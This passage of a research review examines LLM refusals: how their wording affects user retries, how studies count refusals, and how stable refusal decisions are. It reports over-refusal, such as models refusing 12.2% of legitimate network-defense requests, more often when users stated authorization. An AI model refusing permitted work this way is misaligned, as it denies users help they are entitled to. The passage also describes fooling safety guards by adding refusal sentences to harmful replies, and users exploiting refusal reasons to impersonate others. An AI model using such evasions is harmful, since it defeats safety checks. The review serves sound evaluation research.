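These experiments show that a message can change whether its reader tries again, even when the chance of success stays the same. They matter directly when an agent receives a refusal on a person's behalf, but they don't establish how people react. Most of the messages also differ in what they advise. Chandradevan and colleagues came closest to changing only the form, by comparing a bare failure code with an empty list of results. The models declined to answer about 70% of the time after each, averaged over Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and both sets of questions.

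### Removed posts and misheard commands

Most research on people comes from settings other than AI systems. On Reddit, a discussion site whose communities have their own moderators, users don't always get an explanation when their posts are removed. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million posts and found that explanations were associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations written by people worked no better than those from bots. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed users and found that those who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again.

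The explanation may not account for the whole effect, since moderators choose when to give one. Removal may also change behaviour by itself. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a University of Florida study that linked removal to fewer later violations.

Fewer removals can also mean that users have learned to hide violations. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Who, Why, and How*, an analysis of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. The researchers count a user as compliant if the user doesn't post much less afterwards and doesn't have an unusually high share of later posts removed, so someone who breaks the rules without being caught would meet the definition. Longer explanations were associated with less repeat rule-breaking in routine cases but could have the opposite effect in serious ones. Messages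 from bots were associated with the most compliance, so a mechanical source doesn't seem to provoke defiance on Reddit. They did not test whether repeating the same text matters.

The finding that people can learn a rule from an explanation probably carries over to language models, but the size of the effect may not. A Reddit user has an account with a history, and a removal usually stands until a moderator reverses it. A chatbot user can start again in seconds, and a second request may succeed by chance. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that Reddit explanations can also influence other people who read them, whereas a chatbot's refusal is normally private.

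People usually try again when a voice assistant fails. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) recorded older people using Alexa at home for a month. They retried after 238 errors and let 108 pass. The first retry fixed 107 of the 238, the user gave up on 43, and the other 88 led to further retries. Rewording makes sense when a machine has misheard, and people may do the same with a chatbot that understood them and declined, especially if its refusal is vague enough to sound like confusion. No study here measures that, but a message that plainly states a refusal would make it less likely, whether or not the wording is fixed.

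### A reason helps honest and dishonest users

Users can learn from an explanation what to clarify or, if they are dishonest, what to hide. If the library chatbot says that it can't discuss another reader's loans, a visitor who meant their own card can correct the misunderstanding, but a visitor who wants a neighbour's records learns to claim to be the neighbour. Varying the wording changes neither outcome if the reason given stays the same.

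The reason given for a refusal also has to be correct. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat conversations about programming. Of these, 138 contained a refusal, mostly a statement that the model lacked some ability, and the reasons given were not always correct. An honest user who believes a wrong reason will fix the wrong thing or give up on a task the system could have done.

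A user's accurate explanation helps only if the system takes it into account. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from student teams defending live computer networks in an official US competition. Every request was legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that said the work was authorized or part of a competition, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Among prompts containing words such as "exploit", the refusal rates were 50.0% with such a statement and 28.7% without one.

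Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which could explain part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore had these statements removed and the prompts resent, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The reported rates imply only about 100 to 140 prompts, so the drop is roughly ten refusals. The paper describes rewriting the refused prompts but reports no control in which the originals were resent unchanged. If the decisions were unstable, some refusals would have become answers even without the rewriting.

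Campbell and colleagues also identified refusals by phrase matching, which flagged 50% of a validation sample as refusals when human readers found only 35%, so the exact rates are doubtful. But the study shows no sign that stating a legitimate purpose helped these users, and some evidence that it hurt. A refusal that invited them to explain their purpose could have made their next attempt less likely to succeed.

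Anyone can type that they have permission, so there was reason for the models not to rely on that claim. An invitation to clarify works better when it asks for something the system can check. At the library, "Log in to see your own loans" tells an honest visitor how to proceed while giving an impostor little help. A security service could similarly ask defenders to use an account their employer has verified, but this would help only if the model or its guard treats requests from that account differently.

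## Can refusals be counted correctly when their wording varies?

Campbell and colleagues' doubtful refusal rates are an example of a wider problem. People can't read every reply in a large study, so programs do most of the counting, and all of them depend to some extent on how refusals are worded. If the wording differs between models, or changes with an update, the counts can differ even when the same requests are refused.

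### Three ways to count

Phrase matching searches replies for listed phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some lists apply only to the opening words and others to the whole text. The method takes almost no computation, and anyone with the list can reproduce the count exactly.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell refusals from answers. It can recognize refusal phrases that nobody listed, but its accuracy depends on what those examples contained.

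A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that labels each reply according to written instructions. Li and colleagues gave their judge an adapted version of the human coders' codebook, with 25 worked examples. Judges handle indirect language best, but they can be expensive to use in large studies, and a provider may change or withdraw the model.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) still uses phrase matching to count refusals, partly because it is easier to reproduce than a commercial AI judge, and partly because earlier researchers had checked it against human labels on XSTest. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. The paper acknowledges, however, that the method depends on refusals following a familiar template.

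### Measuring accuracy

*A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the biosecurity study whose phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals, tested all three methods on the same 200 hand-labelled replies from 32 models. The list flagged 57 replies, and 53 of them were refusals. Four measures describe this result:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged replies that are refusals: 53 of 57, or 93.0%.
- **Recall** is the share of refusals that the method flags: 53 of 94, or 56.4%.
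- **Specificity** is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone: 102 of 106, or 96.2%. The remaining 3.8% are false positives.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all replies that it labels correctly: 155 of 200, or 77.5%.

Some of that accuracy would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the two labellers kept their own refusal rates but chose at random which replies to label as refusals. The people labelled 47% of the replies as refusals and the phrase list flagged 28.5%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715, or about 0.51. Kappa is therefore 0.54.

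| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Kappa | Refusals reported (true number: 94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 77.5% | 93.0% | 56.4% | 96.2% | 0.54 | 57 |
| Trained classifier | 90.0% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 87.7% | 0.80 | 100 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 94.0% | 97.7% | 89.4% | 98.1% | 0.88 | 86 |

The two human annotators agreed on 90.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.81, so the classifier matched their final labels about as well as they had matched each other. The researchers chose it over GPT-4o because they had about 20,000 replies to label, and GPT-4o would have cost money for each one.

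The classifier made 20 mistakes and GPT-4o made 12, but the classifier's total was closer to the correct number of refusals because its errors partly cancelled out. It wrongly counted 13 replies as refusals and missed 7 real ones, so its total was 6 too high. A method can therefore give a roughly accurate refusal rate while mislabelling many individual replies, and its errors may not cancel out on a different set of replies.

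Phrase matching did better on XSTest, where *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 90.0% agreement (kappa 0.80). The trained classifier, WildGuard, reached 96.3% (kappa 0.93). Both figures cover only the 401 replies on which all three annotators agreed. On the full set of 450, with the majority label taken as correct, WildGuard's agreement falls to 89.5%. Leaving out disputed replies removes the hardest cases, so the results of the two studies aren't directly comparable.

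### A list fits some models better than others

Phrase lists vary widely between studies in recall, the share of refusals they catch. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list found only 36% of the refusals among 50 replies, with no false positives. Campbell and colleagues' list agreed with human readers on 80.0% of a validation sample but flagged 15 percentage points too many replies as refusals, which implies a recall of about 93% and a specificity of only 73%. The list included ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings, which can also appear in replies that answer the question.

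The same list of refusal phrases can also catch a larger share of one model's refusals than another's. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used a detector that checks the start of a reply against such a list. The detector missed 20% of one model's refusals but under 3% of another's. Of the refusals it missed across seven models, 37% opened by deflecting the request, 26% opened by pushing back against it, and 25% were explicit refusals that the list didn't cover, such as those beginning "No, I cannot".

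These errors can distort comparisons between current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted refusals on a pool of 7,664 prompts in two ways, by matching responses against a list of refusal openings and by using a judge. Matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judge gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, matching gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%. GPT-5 mini's measured refusal rate was therefore nearly five times that of Opus 5 with matching, but less than twice as high with the judge.

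The judge's 11.5% refusal rate for Opus 5 appears to cover only the prompts that reached the model. A provider's classifier blocked another 794. Counting those as refusals would raise the rate to 20.7%, almost the same as that of GPT-5 mini, which had no such blocks.

Punctuation can also affect the count. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 used curly apostrophes in 134 replies, while GPT-4o used none. A search pattern for "can't" with a straight apostrophe misses the curly version, so the researchers standardized the apostrophes before counting.

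A phrase list catches either every instance of a fixed refusal or none, and a complete miss is easy to notice because the count drops to zero. If a system picks each refusal at random from ten equally likely sentences, a list that covers seven of them catches about 70% of refusals, and the resulting count can look plausible. An evaluator who has all ten sentences can still catch every refusal. Refusals that a model writes anew each time are harder to count because no complete list of them exists.

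### How two equal models come to look different

Suppose two models each get 1,000 requests and refuse 600 of them. An evaluator counts refusals with a phrase list that wrongly flags 3.8% of answers, as in the biosecurity study. The first model uses familiar phrases, so the list catches 95% of its refusals. The second model refuses less directly, and the list catches 56.4% of its refusals.

For the first model, the list flags 570 refusals and about 15 answers, for a measured refusal rate of 58.5%. For the second, it flags about 338 refusals and 15 answers, for a measured rate of 35.4%. The 23-point gap comes entirely from the wording.

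An evaluator who knows the list's error rates can correct for them. The observed rate is the sum of the refusals the list catches and the answers it wrongly flags:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). For the second model, the formula gives (0.354 + 0.962 − 1) / (0.564 + 0.962 − 1), or 60%. It also gives 60% for the first model.

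Evaluators have to estimate recall and specificity from human-labelled replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for language-model judges, along with a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

### When the correction fails

The error rates have to be measured on the model under test. Suppose the evaluator had labelled an equal mixture of refusals from both models and used the average recall, 75.7%, for each. The corrected rates would be 76% and 44%, so the false gap would grow from 23 points to 32. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration across models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them, which is often untrue. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, the same judge's error ranged from 2% on one catalogue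 to 22% on another.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty when recall is low. If recall is estimated at 56.4% from 94 refusals, the true value could plausibly be from 46% to 66%. For the second model, that range alone puts the corrected rate between about 51% and 74%. If the list flags refusals and answers equally often, recall equals the false-positive rate, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no result.

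Correction can also produce a negative refusal rate when the observed rate is low. For example, if the list wrongly flags 3.8% of answers and the observed refusal rate is 3%, the corrected rate is below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples.

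The correction also fails on Campbell and colleagues' data. With a recall of 93% and a specificity of 73%, it turns their overall refusal rate of 12.2% into about −22%. A list that wrongly flagged 27% of answers would have flagged far more than 12.2% of the replies, so these error rates can't apply to the whole collection.

The choice of validation sample may explain this. The list flagged exactly half of the sample, which would happen if the researchers deliberately took equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. In that case, applying the sample's refusal rates (about 65% for flagged replies and 5% for unflagged ones) to the whole collection gives an overall rate of 12.3%. The reported total may therefore be nearly right even though the list mislabelled many individual replies.

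A phrase list that contains none of a model's usual refusal wordings will count almost no refusals, however many the model gives. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that look for faults in AI agents, similarly argues that a near-zero rate from a judge with low recall gives almost no information about the true rate.

### When stock wording misleads the checker

Familiar wording makes refusals easier to find, but it can also make a harmful answer look like a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to harmful replies and tested nine guards on them. The added sentence left the harmful content unchanged, so it should not have changed the guards' verdicts.

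WildGuard was the most affected. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for up to 37.7% of them, compared with 0.7% for control sentences, such as one naming the capital of France. Both percentages are shares of all the harmful replies, but WildGuard had correctly flagged only 67% of them to begin with, so the refusal sentences undid more than half of its correct verdicts. On a second set of replies, a refusal at the end changed 59% of verdicts.

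The researchers trace the effect to the training data. WildGuard's data contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A model trained on those examples could learn that refusal phrases mean a reply is safe, because no example paired such a phrase with harmful content. Another dataset had almost the same imbalance, and the two guards trained on it were also vulnerable, at 16% and 22%.

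Two other guards were trained on data that included 5,200 more safe replies, which offered other help, explained the harm or redirected the conversation as well as refusing. Refusal sentences changed these guards' verdicts on only about 5% of the harmful replies, close to the rates for the control sentences. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards differ in other ways and nobody retrained the same guard on each kind of data.

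The problem affects refusal counts directly, because WildGuard also labels replies as refusals or answers. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 96.3% of the undisputed XSTest replies, but in Feng and colleagues' test, at least one of three added sentences changed its label from answer to refusal for 51.5% of the harmful replies. A model that opens with a refusal and then answers, as GPT-5 mini often does, could therefore mislead both this classifier and a phrase list.

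Feng and colleagues reduced the fault without retraining by switching off the small set of internal components most associated with it. The share of harmful verdicts that a refusal at the start could change fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. WildGuard still recognized 93% of genuine refusals, down from 98%.

Apologies can have a similar effect on language-model judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that an apology can skew a judge's preferences by up to 98%. In this artificial test, a judge compared a reply with the same reply with an apology added at the start, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The 98% is the share of comparisons in which the judge called the apologetic version safer, minus the share in which it preferred the original.

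In a more realistic test, the judges compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Of the 11 judges, one favoured replies without the apology and two were almost unaffected. All 11 are old, with GPT-4o among the newest, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

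Li and colleagues found that apologies have almost disappeared from newer models' refusals. A judge that favors apologies even moderately could therefore distort comparisons over time by making older models look safer than they are.

Checking a judge against human labels won't necessarily reveal this bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't always the least affected by irrelevant wording. If most safe replies in the test set contain an apology, a judge can score well by labeling replies that contain one as safe. Evaluators can test for this bias by removing the opening apology or refusal from a sample of replies and judging them again.

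### Partial refusals

Some replies are hard for people to classify too. The XSTest annotators disagreed on 49 of the 450 replies, or 11%. In one case, a user asked how to get rid of bed bugs, and the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice but then offered general information. In another, the model answered a request for a restaurant suggestion by asking what kind of food the user's friend liked. Counting all the disputed replies as refusals, rather than none, would raise the refusal rate by 11 percentage points.

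Adding a third category for partial refusals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) defines a partial refusal as a reply that meets the request but adds a disclaimer or some element of refusal. The study compared automatic labels with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score was 98.4% for full refusals but 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for full compliance. The automatic judges often read a disclaimer into replies that people considered ordinary answers. The overall score was still about 92%, because most of the replies were full refusals.

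Clearer instructions may help coders agree. Li and colleagues asked two coders to judge only how much of the requested content each reply delivered, and they agreed on all 100 replies, though the prompts were different from XSTest's. That question has a more definite answer than whether a reply "is a refusal", and the answer doesn't depend on how the reply is worded.

### Comparing groups of people

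A bias audit may test whether a model treats requests about one group of people differently from requests about another. Refusals can be part of that difference, but many audits discard them and score only the remaining replies.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dropping refusals from an audit, using prompts about Americans and North Koreans in situations such as renting a room. Of the three small models they used, only Llama 3.1 refused. In one set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the other, it refused 58 and 33. Sanctions might explain some of the gap, but an audit that drops refusals would miss it.

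Even with the refusals put back in, none of the seven scoring tools identified the gap in refusals, because each scored one reply at a time and a polite refusal rarely contains anything biased. One judge's rate of biased replies about North Koreans fell from 2.4 to 2.0 times the rate for Americans, so Llama appeared to treat North Koreans better, even though it refused more often for them. One dictionary of offensive words did report a larger gap, but only because it listed "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t".

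Differences in wording also nearly hid the gap in refusals. In the second set, the original phrase list missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, Llama appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as those about Americans, but the corrected ratio was 1.76.

Uneven phrasing can also make refusal rates appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests about each of two groups, and a phrase list catches 90% of the refusals for one group and 70% for the other. If the list also wrongly counts 3.8% of non-refusals as refusals, the audit reports rates of 38.3% and 30.3%. With 1,000 requests per group, a standard test would put the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance below one in 1,000. A bigger audit would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

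Refusals differ between groups in length as well as number. Khorramrouz and Levy found that models wrote longer refusals when a harmful request targeted men than when it targeted other gender groups. Such differences may affect some refusal detectors but not others.

Differences in refusal wording may matter for the results in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2026). Liu, Feng and colleagues told four models to imitate different people and then asked for statements about social groups. Wherever refusal rates differed significantly by the gender of the imitated person, they were higher for women. The researchers counted refusals with a classifier because a phrase list had missed many. In one set of replies, the list identified 24.5% as refusals and the classifier identified 29.5%. People checked 100 of the replies that only the classifier had flagged, and 98 were refusals.

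That check confirms that the list missed refusals, but it doesn't show whether the classifier was equally accurate for men and women. The prompts included instructions to copy each person's way of speaking, which could also have affected how the models worded refusals. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on replies from only one of the four models, and they warn that differences in phrasing may affect its results for the others.

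*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) describes a more thorough check. A person labelled 1,540 replies, balanced across models, identities, and harmless and harmful requests. Two judges agreed closely with those labels, with kappas above 0.89. The judges also agreed with each other on the direction of the difference in 42 of 44 pairs of identities, including every pair with a large gap.

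An auditor should measure recall separately for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 90% in one group to 80% in another, they would need about 200 hand-labelled refusals from each.

An audit's result can depend on how the auditor counts partial refusals. In Kashif and colleagues' first set, the three models together refused 43 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 180 about Americans. But they opened 8 answers about North Koreans and 28 about Americans with a disclaimer about being an AI. If an auditor counts those answers as refusals, the totals become 51 and 48, and the gap almost disappears. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting such answers as a separate category, alongside each group's refusal rate and the bias found in the remaining answers.

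## Can an auditor repeat a refusal and tell what produced it?

Even a correctly counted refusal may not happen again. If an auditor reports that a chatbot turned down a legitimate request, the provider can send the same request, get an answer and say there is no problem. The auditor also needs to know whether the model or a guard refused, because retraining the model won't fix an overcautious guard.

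### The same words, the same decision or the same rate

An auditor who repeats a test can get the same exact wording, the same decision to refuse or answer, or the same share of requests refused across the test set. A system that rarely repeats its wording may still make consistent decisions.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the same tests on small open models at a temperature of zero. Between 12% and 58% of the replies were identical word for word, but the verdict on whether a reply was a refusal changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. In nine tests of 100 harmful requests each, the refusal rate moved by at most two percentage points.

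A model's refusal rate can stay about the same between runs even when many individual decisions change. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each of 1,000 prompts, independently each time. If an auditor runs the set twice, about 18% of the prompts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) will get a different decision the second time. But both refusal rates will be close to 90%, and they will usually differ by less than three percentage points.

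An audit that compares two groups of people needs a stable refusal rate, while a complaint about one refused request depends on the decision to refuse. The exact text matters less often, though it might settle a dispute about what a chatbot told someone or help an engineer confirm that an update changed nothing. Randomizing the wording makes the exact text hard to reproduce, but it doesn't have to affect the decision or the rate.

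### How often the decision changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. Each model got every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed (the number that sets the sequence of random draws) for each of the five runs. A judge sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. On average, 7.8% of prompts "flipped" at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at a temperature of 1.

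A prompt counts as flipped if even one of its five replies gets a different label from the rest. The share of flipped prompts is therefore larger than the share of unusual replies. If a model gives its usual kind of reply 95% of the time, five replies to the same prompt will get different labels in about 23% of cases, but two replies will in only 9.5%. So flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs can't be compared directly.

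Many of the flips were also just between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 runs of each prompt, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

The judge's inconsistency caused some of the flips. Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply all five times to 154 prompts at a temperature of 0, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. If it was equally inconsistent on the model's other replies, the judge alone could account for more than half of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature. The judge was much more consistent on Llama 3.1, with mixed labels for only 1 of 643 such prompts.

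Qwen 2.5's exact wording also reveals little about its decision. At a temperature of 0, the model repeated itself word for word on only 17.6% of prompts, but all five labels agreed on about 91%.

Stability depended heavily on the subject. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. For Llama 3.1, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable and no self-harm prompts were, though Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and only 15 were about self-harm.

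Newer commercial models change their decisions too, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* took prompts that a model had refused once, left out those from harmful test sets, and sent each one four more times. The share of prompts that got both refusals and other replies ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 5 at 10.1%.

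These figures depend on how replies that the two judges labelled differently are counted. Under the loosest rule, the share was between 22% and 35% for every model, so the ranking of the models means little. Prompts that a model has refused once also probably include more borderline cases than the full set.

### How many times to ask

Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time. A single test will mislead an auditor 10% of the time. If the auditor asks three times and takes the majority result, it will be misleading only if the model fails to refuse at least twice, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.028, or 2.8%.

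| How often the model refuses | One test misleads | Majority of 3 misleads | Majority of 5 misleads | Majority of 11 misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Repeating a prompt helps most when the model already gives the same decision fairly consistently. For a prompt near the refusal threshold, the majority result is often wrong even after eleven tests, so reporting the count, such as seven refusals out of eleven, is more informative.

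In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1, a single reply matched the majority of all 20 replies to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95.1% of the time. When compared with only the five replies at the same temperature, a single reply agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate how well small samples agree with the majority, because each sampled reply also counts towards that majority. They also come from one small model, so they are a poor basis for a general rule about how many tests to run.

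The most common response to a repeated prompt can hide the failure an audit is looking for. If a model gives dangerous instructions one time in ten when asked, the audit needs to catch such an answer. Three tests will miss it 73% of the time. The auditor needs 29 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Detecting rare failures takes far more tests than that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for reporting instability without estimating how many incidents to expect in real use. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of 100. Over a million such requests, it would fail about 1,000 times.

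### Other reasons for a different result

Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding differences can change a reply. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences significantly affect tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but have a negligible effect on those with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

A small change in token scores may change a borderline decision, but it will hardly affect a model that is almost certain to begin with a refusal. This follows from the formula for token probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and the temperature is 1, a small change *ε* in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* of either one by about *ε* × *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25*ε* when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.01*ε* when *p* is 0.99.

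In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested how often this happens by sending the same prompts to three small models under different batch conditions at a temperature of zero. A person then reviewed 63 cases that automatic scoring had flagged as changed decisions. Only 17 were real changes, which put the corrected rate at about 0.16%. The others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision.

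Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases. With ordinary server software, 22 labels changed, but with a version designed to give the same results whatever the batch size, the wording of every reply stayed the same. Developers can therefore remove the variation caused by batch size, at least on the one type of server tested.

The 0.16% is much lower than Larsen's 7.8%, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen used different models and only harmful prompts, counted a change in any of five runs, and included partial answers and the judge's errors. Most of the apparent changes in decision in Kadadekar's results were false alarms, and randomizing the wording of refusals would give a crude scorer more chances to raise them.

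Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the auditor accesses it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study that asked models to score a pseudoscientific statement about human populations, found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web and in none through the developer interface (API). An auditor who tests only the API may miss refusals that the public sees. Through the API, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports that neither model's refusal reappeared in the next release.

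Providers sometimes change the system without changing its name. In the tests of Claude Opus 5 and the other commercial models above, all but one of the model names could later point to an updated version, so anyone who repeats the tests will be testing whatever the provider is running at the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists changes of hardware, drivers and software libraries as other reasons replies can change. It also cites OpenAI's warning that identical requests may get slightly different replies over time. To help track this, OpenAI let developers set a seed and returned a "system fingerprint", a code meant to show when the set-up has changed.

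An auditor without such a code can look at the direction of the changes. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in 6 of 703 matched trials, and each was the one that refused in three of them. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where 4.6 had not, while the reverse happened once. Chance alone would almost never produce such a lopsided result.

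These releases had separate names, but the same comparison would work for an unannounced update. A milder imbalance is harder to interpret because batching alone can produce one. In Kadadekar's larger set of 15 models, batching turned 159 answers into refusals and 81 refusals into answers, according to automatic scoring.

All these comparisons work with randomized refusals as long as the auditor can tell a refusal from an answer.

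### Which component refused?

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, worked out how many of a system's refusals came from its guard. Each guard checked requests before they reached the model and answered those it blocked with a stored sentence instead of passing them on. The researchers counted replies that matched this sentence exactly as blocks, then had a judge count the refusals among the rest. They did not count near matches as blocks, since these could have included refusals from the model. The method requires no new tests, so it also works on replies that researchers collected earlier for another purpose.

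One comparison tested the same model with two different guards. The system refused 100 of 100 harmful requests with the first guard and 91 with the second, so the two setups looked almost equally safe. But the first guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the second produced none of the 91. The second guard couldn't read the part of the input that contained the request.

All 91 refusals in the other system came from the model, so the model would probably have refused about as many without any guard. The 99 blocks therefore don't show that the guard prevented 99 harmful answers. Exact matching identifies which component refused, but an evaluator also has to run the model without the guard to find out how much the guard adds.

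Zhang and colleagues then looked at a single guard in three settings. The figures below are per 100 harmful requests and cover two models and two ways of disguising the request.

| What the guard could read | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
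| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in real use, because a user who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. It can arise in a test if the evaluator's software passes the original request to the guard. In that setting, the guard lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 59 points compared with no guard, but by only 9 to 20 points when it received the disguised request. Readers of a published result that gave only the total number of refusals couldn't tell how much of the apparent protection came from this mistake.

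### What random wording would take away

In one of the tests in the middle row, the guard blocked 28 requests and the model refused 34, so the guard's share was 45% of the 62. If the guard had drawn each message from a pool of ten sentences and the auditor knew only one of them, exact matching would have found about three blocks, and the guard's share would have appeared to be about 5%.

An auditor who had the whole pool could search for all ten sentences and recover the correct figure, as long as the model never used any of them. If the guard's refusals are plain, the model is likely to use some of the same sentences. GPT-4o, for example, gave most of its bare refusals in one stock sentence. If a guard in front of GPT-4o used that sentence too, exact matching could not separate the guard's refusals from the model's, even though the guard's wording was fixed. The guard therefore needs distinctive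 wording whether it uses one sentence or ten.

Without the pool, the auditor could look for sentences that recur word for word, since each of the ten would appear about three times in the 28 blocks. This could work if the model rarely repeated itself, but not if it often gave the same bare refusal. If the guard composed a new message every time, the auditor would have nothing to match and would have to guess from the style. Nobody could then reliably tell the guard's refusals from the model's in old test results unless the system had also kept a log.

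Outsiders can also use such regularities to tell which component refused, so a developer may have a security reason to remove them.

Auditors can also use evidence other than the wording. In the tests of newer commercial models described earlier, the researcher used the stop signals and error codes that providers return to separate blocks from written refusals. Classifier blocks made up about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals overall, and 74% of those on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Different refusal wording would not have changed these figures.

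Even when refusals look uniform, their source can remain unclear if evaluators don't separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the provider's filter. In *RefusalBench*, the recorded reason for 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models was "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues suggest that this reflects a small set of standard refusals. But their scoring rules automatically gave that reason to any reply that a provider's filter had blocked, so some of the uniformity may come from the scoring. They sensibly apply their results to Anthropic's whole service, not to the model alone.

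### Which audits are affected

Randomized wording interferes with audits that rely on the text of a refusal. Without a log or reason code, an auditor can't reliably tell from the wording whether a guard or a model produced a refusal. A test that compares new replies with saved ones character by character will report a change every time the system draws a different sentence. If a user produces a screenshot of a refusal, the auditor needs the full list of possible messages to check whether the system could have sent it. Phrase matching is also less reliable if the list of phrases is incomplete, as the previous section explained.

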